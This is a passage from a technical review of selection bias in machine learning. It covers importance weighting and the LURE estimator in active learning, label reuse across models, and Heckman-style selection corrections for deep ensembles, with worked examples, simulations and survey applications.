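where Qₜ is 1 if the algorithm requested the label and 0 if it did not. Because Qₜ equals 1 with probability pₜ, the ratio Qₜ/pₜ averages 1, and the expected value of the estimate is the loss over the whole population.

The probabilities must stay above some minimum, p_min. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that training on the weighted labels then converges to the best model in the chosen class, even if no model in that class fits the data perfectly. This may need up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1.

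In experiments the method did much better than this, though none of the final models was a deep network. One version sets pₜ to the largest difference in loss on case t between any two models that still fit the earlier labels well, so it requests labels mostly where plausible models disagree. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, a linear classifier trained this way with fewer than a third of the 2,000 labels performed about as well as one trained on all of them. A simpler version, which used disagreement among ten decision trees, requested between 40% and 82% of the labels on five other data sets. Its error rate was within one percentage point of the rate with full labelling on four of them and about three points lower on the fifth.

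### The levelled estimator for a pool

Most active learning picks from a fixed pool and never labels the same case twice. Weighting each pick by 1/(N × its chance) is then wrong, because a new pick represents only the cases that have no label yet. Farquhar and colleagues derived the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) for this setting, "risk" being another word for average loss. It uses these symbols:

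- N is the number of cases in the pool at the start.
- M is the total number of labels.
- m is the position of a pick in the sequence, from 1 to M.
- qₘ is the probability, just before pick m, of choosing the case that the rule then chose.
- ℓₘ is the model's loss on that case.

Before pick m, we know the losses on the m − 1 labelled cases, so only the total over the others needs an estimate. The ratio ℓₘ/qₘ is an unbiased one. To see this, multiply each remaining case's ℓ/q by its chance q and add the results, which gives the sum of the remaining losses. Pick m therefore yields an unbiased estimate of the pool average:

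aₘ = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ₋₁ + ℓₘ/qₘ) / N.

A simple average of these estimates is also unbiased, but it counts early picks too heavily. With a pool of 100, ten labels and purely random picks, the weights run from 1.09 for the first pick to 0.91 for the last. LURE gives later estimates slightly more influence, so that the expected weight is 1 at every position. Collecting the terms for each loss gives

LURE = (1/M) Σ vₘℓₘ,

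vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

For the first pick from a pool of 100 with ten labels in total, the weight is v₁ = 1 + (90/99) × (1/(100q₁) − 1).

| Chance of the case at the first pick | 1/(100q₁) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Under random choice, every case has a 0.01 chance of being labelled and a weight of 1. A case with a chance of 0.05 was five times as likely to be labelled, so its weight is about a quarter. A case with a chance of 0.002 gets a weight above 1 because it also represents similar cases that the rule passed over.

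The last row is for a rule that always picks the case with the top score. This rule breaks the estimator's main requirement, that every remaining case has some chance of being picked at each step. If a group of cases never has a chance of being picked, the estimate is too low by the sum of their losses divided by N.

LURE estimates the average over the pool, which matches the target population's average only if the pool is a random sample of that population. The weights correct only for the recorded selection probabilities, so they do not help if annotators skipped cases for unrecorded reasons related to the outcome. The proof also assumes that the model does not depend on the labels used in the estimate, which is reasonable when testing a finished model but false during training.

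### From scores to probabilities

Farquhar and colleagues give two ways to turn a top-score rule into one with usable probabilities. The softmax rule gives case i, with score sᵢ, the probability

qᵢ = exp(Tsᵢ) / Σ exp(Tsⱼ),

where the sum runs over the remaining cases and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the rule prefers high scores. (In many other fields a high temperature has the opposite effect.) With T = 10,000, a difference in score of 0.00023 makes one case ten times as likely as another. With T = 10, the same preference requires a difference of 0.23.

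The epsilon-greedy rule picks a case at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the case with the top score. With 100 cases and ε = 0.1, the top case has a probability of 0.901 at the first pick and every other case has 0.001. If ten cases are labelled in total, the first pick gets a weight of 0.10 if it is the top case and 9.18 if it is any other. A lower-scoring case would therefore count about 90 times as much as the top one, which can make the estimate unstable.

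The softmax rule depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking, which is a problem for MC dropout. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, dropout's mutual information scores fell within a narrow range, so they used a different Bayesian network for their main tests. Varying the temperature from 1,000 to 20,000 had fairly little effect on their results. The weighted estimates became more variable at very high temperatures, and selection was almost random at low ones.

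A loop that labels the nine top-scoring cases and one random case per round needs a different calculation, because the scores fully determine which nine are chosen. Each random pick gives an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool for a model that took no part in the loop, such as one already in service. The analyst multiplies the loss on the random case by the number of cases it was drawn from, adds the losses on all cases labelled before it, and divides by the size of the pool. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over 20 rounds is less so.

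### Training with the weights

Farquhar and colleagues first tested LURE on fixed models. The plain average loss was too high for both linear regression on artificial data and a Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits, and LURE removed this bias. It increased the variance for linear regression, where the selection rule favoured points far from those already labelled, which did not reliably have high losses. The variance for the digits was similar or lower. In theory, a rule that made each case's chance of selection proportional to its loss would give the exact pool average from a single label, but using it would require already knowing the losses.

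They then trained new models on the selected cases, with and without the weights. Linear regression had a lower test loss with the weights and came close to the best possible line with few labels. The Bayesian network, which had about 80,000 parameters and started from ten labels, had slightly worse test loss and accuracy with the weights. Weighting also made results slightly worse on pictures of clothing and on a version of the digits in which all classes were equally common. It made little difference for MC dropout.

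Reweighting helps the straight line because a line cannot fit the curved relation everywhere. Reducing its errors in one region increases them in another, and the weights balance these errors according to each region's share of the population. Reweighting helps a network less if it can fit both regions.

### Overfitting bias and depth uncertainty networks

Farquhar and colleagues explain the results for networks by a second bias, which they call overfitting bias. A trained model fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on the population. They measure this bias as the population loss minus the LURE estimate on the training cases. Selecting hard cases has the opposite effect, because it raises the unweighted training loss.

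Suppose a network's true average loss is 0.50. Overfitting lowers the weighted loss on its training cases to 0.35, but the unweighted loss is 0.47 because those cases are harder than average. Weighting removes the selection bias but moves the estimate further from the true value. Measurements in the same study fit this pattern. For linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias. For the Bayesian network, the two biases had opposite signs, and overfitting bias was about as large as selection bias on digits and larger on clothing pictures.

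This cancellation does not fully explain why the unweighted networks predicted better. Adding the same amount to every candidate network's loss would not change which one training produces. To improve predictions, the selected cases would have to lead training towards networks that overfit less, which is what Farquhar and colleagues mean when they compare the selection bias to regularisation.

In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested the account on a network that overfits little. A depth uncertainty network predicts after each layer and learns how much probability to give each depth. Shallow depths produce simpler functions, and the network can shift towards deeper ones as labels accumulate. In *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), the same team found that the depth uncertainty network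 performed better than other Bayesian networks on 10 of 15 data sets, and on those it also overfitted less than MC dropout.

If weighting failed because of overfitting bias, it should have helped these networks. In experiments on nine regression data sets, most repeated 40 times, LURE removed the bias from loss estimates on fixed networks, but using it in training had almost no effect on the test negative log-likelihood.

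Murray and colleagues propose that the weights reduce bias but increase variance by about as much. A few large weights make the fitted network depend heavily on a few cases. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw².

If nine labels have a weight of 0.27 and a tenth has 4.64, the ten labels count for only a little more than two equally weighted ones. A straight line can tolerate this loss because it needs few labels, but a flexible network cannot. Murray and colleagues also argue that variance cannot cancel a statistical bias, because it always adds to the squared bias in a model's expected error.

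The variance explanation accounts for why weighting helped in linear regression but not in networks, but Murray and colleagues did not measure the added variance directly. Their test of the older account is also less decisive than it looks. That account's prediction that weighting should help depends on whether selection bias was larger than overfitting bias in these networks, and the paper contradicts itself on this. The temperature was also only 10, which may have kept many weights close to 1. Murray and colleagues contrast this with a temperature of 10,000 in the earlier linear regression, but Farquhar and colleagues list that value for their neural network and a different setting for the regression.

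### Networks that fit every label

Weights may also have little effect because a large network can fit all its training labels. If the loss on every case is close to zero, multiplying some losses by 5 and others by 0.3 barely changes the next training update. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) is the standard study of this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated parts of it on a small scale.

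Vo trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with relative weights on the two classes ranging from 1:128 to 128:1. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After about 230 passes through the data, the networks classified about half of the test images as dogs regardless of the class weights. A penalty on large network weights partly restored the effect of class weighting, but dropout during training did not. The experiment used three random starts per setting.

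This suggests that weight decay and the length of training partly determine whether reweighting an ensemble has any effect. However, the experiment varied the importance of classes, not the inputs within them. Vo's separate test of covariate shift is uninformative because all the models scored about 50% on a two-class task.

More recent theoretical work by Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, identifies a case where better weights can help. The labelled and target populations differ in many inputs, but only some of these matter for the outcome. Weighting for a shift in an irrelevant input, such as the make of camera, increases variance without correcting any relevant difference, even if the weights are exactly right.

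Their method first trains a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the outcome. It then estimates weights from those features by training a classifier to distinguish labelled from target cases, and fits the final model with these weights. This averages the weights of cases with the same features. If the features retain everything in the inputs relevant to the outcome, the guaranteed rate of learning depends on the number of features d and not on the number of inputs p. For functions of smoothness β, the bound on the excess loss with n labels shrinks roughly like n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)). With β = 2, 20 inputs and 4 features, that is n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/12), so 10,000 labels would reduce the bound to about 10% of its starting value instead of 46%, ignoring constants.

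The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six data sets, so weighting can improve networks. The result depends on features learned from the selected labels, and those features may miss something that matters only in a region the selection undersampled. Jiao and colleagues also cite theory that unweighted training already learns at the best possible rate in some settings.

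Limiting the largest weights is a simpler way to reduce variance. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a flattened weight for this purpose. If w is the ordinary weight, the flattened one is

w / (αw + 1 − α),

which can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, a weight of 50 falls to 8.5, while a weight of 1 stays at 1. The price is some remaining bias, because rare cases no longer count in full.

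### Loss estimates, predictions and spread

Reweighting might improve the estimate of a model's loss, the model's predictions, or the spread. These effects are often discussed together, but the evidence is strongest for loss estimates. If the selection probabilities are known and never zero, LURE is unbiased for any fixed model, and researchers now use it to estimate a model's loss from test cases chosen by an acquisition rule. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models and points out that a random test sample is also unbiased, so the only possible gain is lower variance. That gain depends on an acquisition rule that finds cases with high losses. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also builds on LURE.

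The training experiments showed that a better loss estimate does not guarantee a better network. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training from incomplete or indirect labels, where unbiased loss estimates can lead deep networks to overfit. The proposed remedy is a biased estimate whose bias disappears as the amount of data grows.

There is almost no direct evidence on how reweighting affects the ensemble's spread. Farquhar and colleagues reported test loss and accuracy, and Murray and colleagues reported negative log-likelihood. Negative log-likelihood combines errors in the prediction with errors in the stated uncertainty, so other changes could hide a change in the spread. Neither study compared the spread of weighted and unweighted ensembles or measured coverage in regions that the selection undersampled.

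The spread would probably miss the main drawback of weighting, which is the added variance from which rare cases the rule happened to select. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same cases with the same weights, so a heavily weighted case pulls them all in the same direction.

Suppose each ensemble member is fitted to one label, y = 1, with a penalty that pulls its prediction g towards zero. It minimises w(1 − g)² + 9g², where w is the label's weight. The solution is g = w/(w + 9), which is 0.10 for a weight of 1 and 0.34 for a weight of 4.64. If the true average outcome is 0 and the label was high by chance, the larger weight more than triples the error. If the true average is 1, the larger weight reduces the error from 0.90 to 0.66. The members agree with each other in both cases, so their spread does not show whether weighting helped.

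An analyst with a fully labelled data set can test this by simulating the selection many times with different random draws, each time training one ensemble with weights and one without. If the predictions vary more between repetitions than the ensemble's spread indicates, and weighting widens that gap, weighting has made the stated uncertainty less reliable. Weighted conformal prediction uses similar weights to set the width of intervals, but it does not depend on weighted training.

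### Reusing selected labels with another model

Labeled data often stay in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. A team may also select cases with MC dropout because it takes little compute, then train a deep ensemble on them. In both situations, the selected data may suit the new model less well than a random sample would.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this on four text-classification tasks with a support vector machine (SVM) and two neural networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The table gives the LSTM's percentage accuracy after training on 20% of the pool.

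| Task | Random cases | Chosen by the LSTM | Chosen by the SVM | Chosen by the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| Subjective or objective | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Type of question | 71.5 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| Customer reviews | 68.0 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 |

Across all three models at this size, cases a model chose for itself gave better accuracy than random ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, but cases another model chose did so in only 10 of 24. Many of the differences were below one percentage point. Another model's selections worked better for finding names in text, where they were at least as good as random ones in every comparison.

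Pretrained language models are more alike, and reusing selected data between them is safer. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested 72 transfers between three such models. Over the whole learning curve, 40 were better than random selection, 15 were about equal and 17 were worse. When the first ten rounds, which added 500 labels, were excluded, only 5 were worse. Selecting by entropy alone accounted for 11 of the 17 failures, compared with 2 for a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity.

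These studies did not weight the labels, but weighting would not necessarily have solved the problem. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that their method was suitable for building new data sets because the selection bias is known. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) shows the limits of this idea with an example in which cases lie along a line in four clusters with alternating classes. The two outer clusters each hold 1% of the cases. A linear classifier can place only one boundary, so it requests labels mostly near the middle. A more flexible model could classify the outer clusters correctly, but it receives fewer examples of them than random sampling would provide. Weighting restores these clusters' share of the loss, but the model still has too few examples to learn them in detail.

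Large weights can also do harm. In another artificial example, a sparse ring of outliers surrounds two dense clusters. With 10,000 unlabelled cases available, a model with curved boundaries had an error rate of 2.1% when trained on the weighted selection and 1.6% when trained on random cases. The higher error was often due to one outlier with a very large weight. On real data sets, van Tulder and Loog found that removing the weights sometimes improved the new model and sometimes made it worse. They conclude that the selected data are guaranteed to be reusable on every problem only if the new model is almost the same as the model that selected them.

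A team that expects to change models should therefore keep a good share of randomly chosen labelled examples in the data set. The direction of reuse also matters. In the image experiments of Beluch and colleagues, selections transferred well from the ensemble to dropout, but not from dropout to the ensemble. A test set with known selection probabilities, kept out of both training and selection, gives an unbiased loss estimate for each new model, so the team can compare weighted and unweighted training before choosing one.

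## Correcting for selection that depended on the outcome

When an unrecorded factor affected both the choice of cases and their outcomes, more labels and better weights do not remove the error. Econometricians address this by modelling selection and outcome together. The standard method comes from Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), a working paper whose final version appeared in 1979. Heckman applied it to the wages and working hours of 1,735 married women, only 812 of whom had worked in 1966. The data contained no wages for the others, and women who could expect good pay may have been more likely to work.

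### Two equations with correlated errors

The model has a selection equation and an outcome equation. A case has a label if

wᵀγ + u > 0,

and its outcome is

y = f(x) + ε.

Here w holds the recorded variables that affect selection, γ holds their coefficients, and u represents everything unrecorded that affects selection, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant. The function f(x) is the average outcome of all cases with inputs x, and ε is the noise. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations 1 and σ. If ρ is zero, selection is on observables. If ρ is positive, cases whose unrecorded factors make them more likely to be labeled also tend to have outcomes above f(x).

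The bias follows in three steps, with c standing for wᵀγ:

1. For jointly normal errors, the average of ε at a given u is ρσu.
2. A labelled case must have u > −c. The average of u over that range is λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(c) is the chance of a label. This quantity is called the inverse Mills ratio.
3. The average outcome among labelled cases is therefore f(x) + ρσλ(c), and the last term is the bias.

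The bias is small where nearly every case has a label, because the labelled cases are close to typical. Where only one case in twenty has a label, the labelled cases have unusually high values of u, so the bias is larger. The table shows the effect for ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5.

| Chance of a label | λ | Bias | Noise among labelled cases (standard deviation) | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
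| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 87% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 17% |

Selection also reduces the noise variance of the labelled outcomes to σ²(1 − ρ²λ(λ + c)), so a model trained on them underestimates the noise. The last column gives the coverage of intervals from a network that has learned the labelled mean and noise perfectly. All members of an ensemble would learn the same shifted mean, so their spread would not reveal the error.

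Heckman recognised that λ acts like a variable missing from the regression. An analyst who can estimate it can put it back:

1. Fit a probit model, which estimates the chance of a label as Φ(wᵀγ), to all cases, labelled and unlabelled.
2. Calculate λ for each labelled case.
3. Regress y on x and λ using the labelled cases. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the equation estimates f(x).

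The first step, estimating the chance of selection, requires the recorded variables of the unlabelled cases. A bank that has deleted its refused applications cannot do this without outside information.

Correcting for selection also makes sense only if the target population includes cases that would not have been selected. O'Neill (2025) points out in *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* that the uncorrected average is the right prediction for cases that will pass through the same selection as the training data. For example, a lender forecasting defaults on loans that its officers have already approved should keep the bias term.

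### Separating the bias from the true relation

If w and x contain the same variables, λ is a function of x. A linear f(x) cannot reproduce the curve of λ, so the regression can in principle separate the two. But the result depends entirely on the exact shape of λ, and Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, warn that analysts can seldom justify that shape on substantive grounds. A deep network makes this worse because it can represent f(x) + ρσλ as easily as f(x), so it can fit the labelled averages equally well with any value of ρσ.

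An instrument solves this problem. It is a variable z that affects whether a case has a label but does not affect the outcome, so it belongs in w and not in x. Suppose f(x) = 2 at some x, and two groups of cases there differ only in z. Each case in the first group has a 0.5 chance of being labelled, and each case in the second has a 0.05 chance. With the values in the table, the labelled outcomes average 2.36 in the first group and 2.93 in the second. Since z does not affect outcomes, the difference of 0.57 must come from selection. The groups' values of λ differ by 1.26, so ρσ is 0.57/1.26, or about 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 × 0.80 from 2.36 recovers the true average of 2.

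An analyst who ignores selection could mistake the instrument for a cause of the outcome. Heckman gives the example of young children, who affect whether a woman works. In data on working women alone, having young children may therefore appear to affect wages even if it does not.

### Building the correction into an ensemble

Howe replaced the linear outcome equation with a deep network, kept the selection equation linear, and trained five networks from different random starts. Before running experiments, Howe checked the ordinary linear versions against published results from a health-insurance study and matched every coefficient to within three millionths.

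The two-step version works as follows:

1. A probit model fitted to all cases gives each one an estimated λ.
2. Each network learns f(x) from the labelled cases by fitting y ≈ f(x) + bλ, where b is a single number learned at the same time.
3. A further formula corrects the noise estimate, since the labelled outcomes vary too little.
4. At prediction time, the user drops bλ, averages the five values of f(x) and calculates the total variance as in an ordinary deep ensemble.

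The joint version trains both equations at once by maximising the likelihood of all the data. An unlabelled case contributes log Φ(−c), the log of its probability of having no label. A labelled case contributes the log density of its outcome plus

log Φ((c + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²)), where e = (y − f(x))/σ.

This second term is the log probability that a case with this outcome would have a label. When ρ is positive, a labelled case with a low c is more likely to have an outcome above f(x) than below it. When ρ is zero, the term reduces to log Φ(c), and the two equations can be fitted separately.

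The joint version needs a warm-up because a flexible f(x) can fit the selection bias early in training, while the estimate of ρ stays near zero. In one tuning run without a warm-up, the estimate was 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe therefore fixed ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data, so that the network first learns the average outcome of the labelled cases at each x, including the bias. Because z is not an input, the network cannot reproduce differences between labelled cases with the same x but different z. Once ρ is trained too, those differences move its estimate towards the true value. The two-step version does not need a warm-up because λ is fixed before the network is trained, and Howe recommends it as the default.

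### The controlled experiment

Howe tested these methods on the simulated data mentioned earlier, with x spread evenly between −3 and 3 and outcomes given by

y = sin(1.5x) + 0.5x + ε, with σ = 0.5.

The chance that a case was labeled fell smoothly from about 0.95 to about 0.05 as x rose, and half of the 2,000 training cases had labels. Selection also depended on a random instrument z and on u, whose correlation with the noise was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Howe ran each setting with eight random seeds and measured coverage on new cases drawn from the whole population. The selected-against region was the range of x where the chance of a label was 0.3 or less.

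The table gives results for that region with ρ = 0.9 and the instrument present. The importance weights used the exact selection probabilities from the simulation, which nobody would have in practice.

| Method | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 0.002 |
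| Joint likelihood | 89.1% | near 0 |

MC dropout behaved like the deep ensemble. At ρ = 0.6, the ensemble covered 77.8% of outcomes and the two-step correction covered 88.8%. At ρ = 0, the uncorrected methods had no coverage problem. Howe trained other networks with the selection equation but with ρ fixed at zero, and these covered 69.3% of outcomes, so most of the improvement came from modelling the correlation.

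The simulation met every assumption of the model: normal errors, constant noise and a valid instrument. It shows that the correction can fix an ensemble's intervals when these assumptions hold, but real data may not meet them.

### Why exact weights increase the bias

Importance weighting increased the bias by about half. In the loan example, every applicant with the same file had the same weight, so weighting changed nothing. Here the weights depend on z as well as x, and they are larger for the cases with the most distorted outcomes.

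Suppose 1,000 cases share the same x. Because of z, half have a 0.5 chance of a label and half a 0.05 chance, which gives 250 labelled cases in one group and 25 in the other. From the earlier table, their outcomes are too high by 0.36 and 0.93 on average. The unweighted bias is

(250 × 0.36 + 25 × 0.93)/275 = 0.41.

Importance weights of 2 and 20 make each group count as 500 cases, so the weighted bias is the simple average of 0.36 and 0.93, or 0.64. The weights restore the population's mix of z values, which has no bearing on the outcome, by giving far more influence to cases that needed an exceptionally high u to get a label. These figures are close to the biases of 0.44 and 0.68 that Howe measured.

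Weights based on x alone would leave the bias at each x unchanged, as in the loan example. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) took 10,459 loans with known outcomes and simulated ten officers whose decisions depended partly on an unrecorded factor. Consistent with this, weighting by recorded features gave about the same accuracy over 50 repetitions as training on the labelled loans without weights.

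### Results without an instrument

Howe repeated the experiment with z removed from the selection. The table again shows the selected-against region at ρ = 0.9.

| Method | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 28.8% | not reported |
| Two-step correction | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Joint likelihood | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The uncorrected ensemble did much worse without z, because z had caused some cases to be selected for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. Selection now depends more heavily on u.

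The two-step correction removed little of the bias, if any. According to the formula, the uncorrected bias in this region ranges from 0.52, where the chance of a label is 0.3, to 0.93, where it is 0.05. The bias remaining after correction was 0.778, well within that range. Because λ was now a function of x alone, the networks could fit the labelled data with almost any split between f(x) and bλ.

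The joint likelihood's coverage of 84.7% is misleading, because its predictions were too high by more than one standard deviation of the noise. Its estimate of ρ was 0.14 instead of 0.9. The five networks settled on different solutions, and the added spread widened the intervals around a biased mean. If the bias were the same throughout the region, an interval would have to be about ± 1.1 to reach this coverage, while a correctly centred one needs only ± 0.82. The wider interval would run from about 0.5 below the true average to 1.7 above it.

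The wider spread reflects a real ambiguity, since the data barely determine ρ. But the networks' average was still far too high, and the spread is not guaranteed to grow enough to make up for this. Without the instrument, the joint method also had higher coverage than the two-step method, so a user comparing coverage alone would choose the joint method and miss that both predictions were wrong. Howe concludes that without an instrument, neither the prediction nor the coverage should be trusted.

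The same problem appeared in real data. Public tables of benchmark scores are also selected, because researchers choose which benchmarks to report for their models. Howe fitted the linear model to such tables without an instrument, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation reached its limit of 1 or −1. The other estimates included 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. An estimate that is at the limit, or that changes greatly between random seeds, is a sign that selection cannot be separated from the true relation using the data.

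### California house prices and wine quality

Howe also used two real data sets with complete outcomes and hid half of the training labels by a known rule. Cases with high predicted outcomes were less likely to keep their labels. The rule also used a random instrument and the part of the outcome that a linear prediction missed, which served as the unrecorded factor. The table gives calibration error within the selected-against regions at ρ = 0.8, where lower is better. The last row is for an ensemble trained on all the labels.

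| Method | California house prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step correction | 0.051 | 0.138 |
| Gaussian process | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| MC dropout | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Ensemble trained on all labels | 0.026 | 0.049 |

The two-step correction had the lowest error of the methods that used only the selected labels, but its nominal 90% intervals covered only 77.5% of the outcomes that selection disfavoured for houses and 64.1% for wine. Dropout and the Gaussian process sometimes matched or exceeded that coverage, but their intervals were too wide elsewhere. Howe therefore relied mainly on regional calibration error, which penalises both low coverage and overly wide intervals.

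On the wine data, even the ensemble trained on all labels covered too few outcomes, so selection was not the only problem. When ρ was zero and no correction was needed, coverage on the California data was about 72% with the correction and 74% without it, so the correction did little harm. However, the rule that hid the labels supplied a valid instrument, so this experiment does not show how the method performs on data an institution has selected.

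### Assumptions that may fail

The correction depends most on the assumption of normality where labels are scarcest. At a 0.05 chance of selection, λ is 2.06 because of the shape of the normal curve's upper tail, which the analyst cannot check without the missing outcomes. Winship and Mare explain that the two-step method needs only u to be normal and the average ε to be linear in u, while joint likelihood needs u and ε to be jointly normal. They cite studies of a simpler selection model in which wrongly assuming normality caused little bias when 75% of outcomes were observed, but substantial bias in almost every case when fewer than half were observed, and the observed share is well below half in selected-against regions.

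Howe's model also uses one noise level σ for all cases. If σ varies with x, the bias ρσλ varies with it, so a single coefficient on λ corrects too much where the noise is low and too little where it is high. The selection equation is also linear, so the modelled chance of testing can only rise or only fall with age. If a clinic mostly tests the very young and the very old, the model will give the wrong λ.

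O'Neill relaxes some of these assumptions by using sums of decision trees in both equations. In simulations with a valid instrument and an error correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals from ordinary tree models trained on the selected cases covered the average outcome only 51% to 68% of the time. Adding the selection equation raised coverage to between 90% and 98%. This supports Howe's main finding with a different kind of model. Intervals from linear selection models covered the average outcome at most 23% of the time when the true outcome relation was curved, so the outcome equation needs to be flexible too. O'Neill also describes a version that replaces the normal errors with a mixture of normal distributions, but has not yet reported simulation results for it.

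The corrected ensemble's spread leaves out part of the uncertainty in the correction because all five networks use the same probit estimates and the same labelled cases. If they estimated ρσ as 0.35 instead of 0.45, their predictions would all be too high by about 0.21 where λ is 2.06. An analyst can measure the missing uncertainty by resampling the cases and repeating both steps each time, but this requires training many more networks.

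Classifiers need a different calculation. With a yes-or-no outcome, the noise is inside the function that produces the probability, so the effect of selection is no longer a separate term proportional to λ. Mai and colleagues describe a joint likelihood that instead averages over many random draws of the noise. They found that this was not enough to train a good classifier, because unlabelled cases contribute nothing to learning the outcome equation. They therefore give those cases provisional labels from another classifier, which was itself trained on the selected data.

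Winship and Mare describe studies of job-training programmes that compared related corrections with randomised experiments. The corrected estimates came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did. They still often differed substantially from those results and changed with the variables in the selection equation, although small samples made the comparison imprecise.

### Finding an instrument

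Chen and colleagues set out three conditions for an instrument. Among cases with the same recorded inputs, it must:

- change the chance of a label;
- be unrelated to the unrecorded factors and the true outcome;
- affect the recorded outcome only by affecting whether anyone records it.

The data can show whether the first condition holds. The other two require knowledge of how people assigned and labelled the cases.

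Howe suggests candidates in machine learning, including the annotator, site, sensor, batch, and randomness in an acquisition rule, though each could fail in a particular way.

| Candidate | How it could affect labelling | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Some annotators skip more cases | They also give different labels to the same case |
| Site | Some hospitals order more tests | Their patients are sicker in unrecorded ways |
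| Batch | The labelling budget changes over time | The outcomes change over time too |
| Random exploration | A lottery decides which labels to request | It changes too few requests to have much effect |

Random exploration is the safest of these because the analyst controls the random draw. If every case drawn gets a label, those cases are a representative sample and need no correction. The draw is useful as an instrument when people can refuse or skip a request.

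This situation arises in health surveys. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, studied HIV testing in rural South Africa, where only 45% of the women contacted agreed to a test. Their two instruments were which interviewer visited and whether the household received a food voucher worth 50 rand. The vouchers came late in the survey and were not randomised, but after accounting for the month, recipient households resembled the others on recorded characteristics. Among women, 58% of those in recipient households agreed to a test, compared with 42% of the others.

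About 27% of the tested women had HIV, and filling in missing results from recorded characteristics gave an estimate of 28%. The preferred selection model gave 37%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 41%. Using only the interviewer or only the voucher gave similar estimates, 37% and 39%, which makes it less likely that either was badly flawed. For men, the corresponding model gave 21%, but its interval of 17% to 25% was too wide to show that there was bias.

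*Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* (Palma, Marra and colleagues, 2022) applied the interviewer instrument to surveys of 142,706 people in seven African countries. Weighting by recorded characteristics never changed the uncorrected estimate by more than 1.3 percentage points. For men in Tanzania, weighting gave a prevalence of 3.8% and the selection model gave 7.9%, while in Uganda the two methods gave nearly the same estimate. The true rates are unknown, so these differences do not prove that the selection models were right.

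Both studies also tried replacing the joint normal distribution with copulas, functions that can link two error distributions in different ways, for example by making the link stronger at one extreme. Palma and colleagues compared 19 copulas and kept the best-fitting one. Such comparisons show how sensitive the answer is to the assumed link, but a good fit to the labelled cases cannot confirm that the link holds for the missing ones.

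### Bounds with weaker assumptions

A valid instrument may not determine the true average without further assumptions. Chen and colleagues give a formula for that average that holds if the instrument's effect on selection is unrelated to the unrecorded factors that predict the outcome. With two decision-makers, the formula divides the difference in their rates of observed successes by the difference in their selection rates.

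The two loan officers described earlier break this condition. From similar groups of 100 applicants, the stricter officer makes 50 loans, of which 41 are repaid, and the more lenient one makes 80, of which 59 are repaid. The formula gives (0.59 − 0.41)/(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60, but the true repayment rate is 0.70. The formula estimates the repayment rate of the lenient officer's extra borrowers, who were mostly weaker applicants.

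Bounds avoid this assumption. As calculated earlier, the stricter officer's records allow a rate between 0.41 and 0.91, depending on what the refused applicants would have done. The lenient officer's records allow a rate between 0.59 and 0.79. Both groups have the same true rate, so it must lie in both ranges, which leaves 0.59 to 0.79. Chen and colleagues prove that taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across decision-makers gives the narrowest range that the data support under these assumptions.

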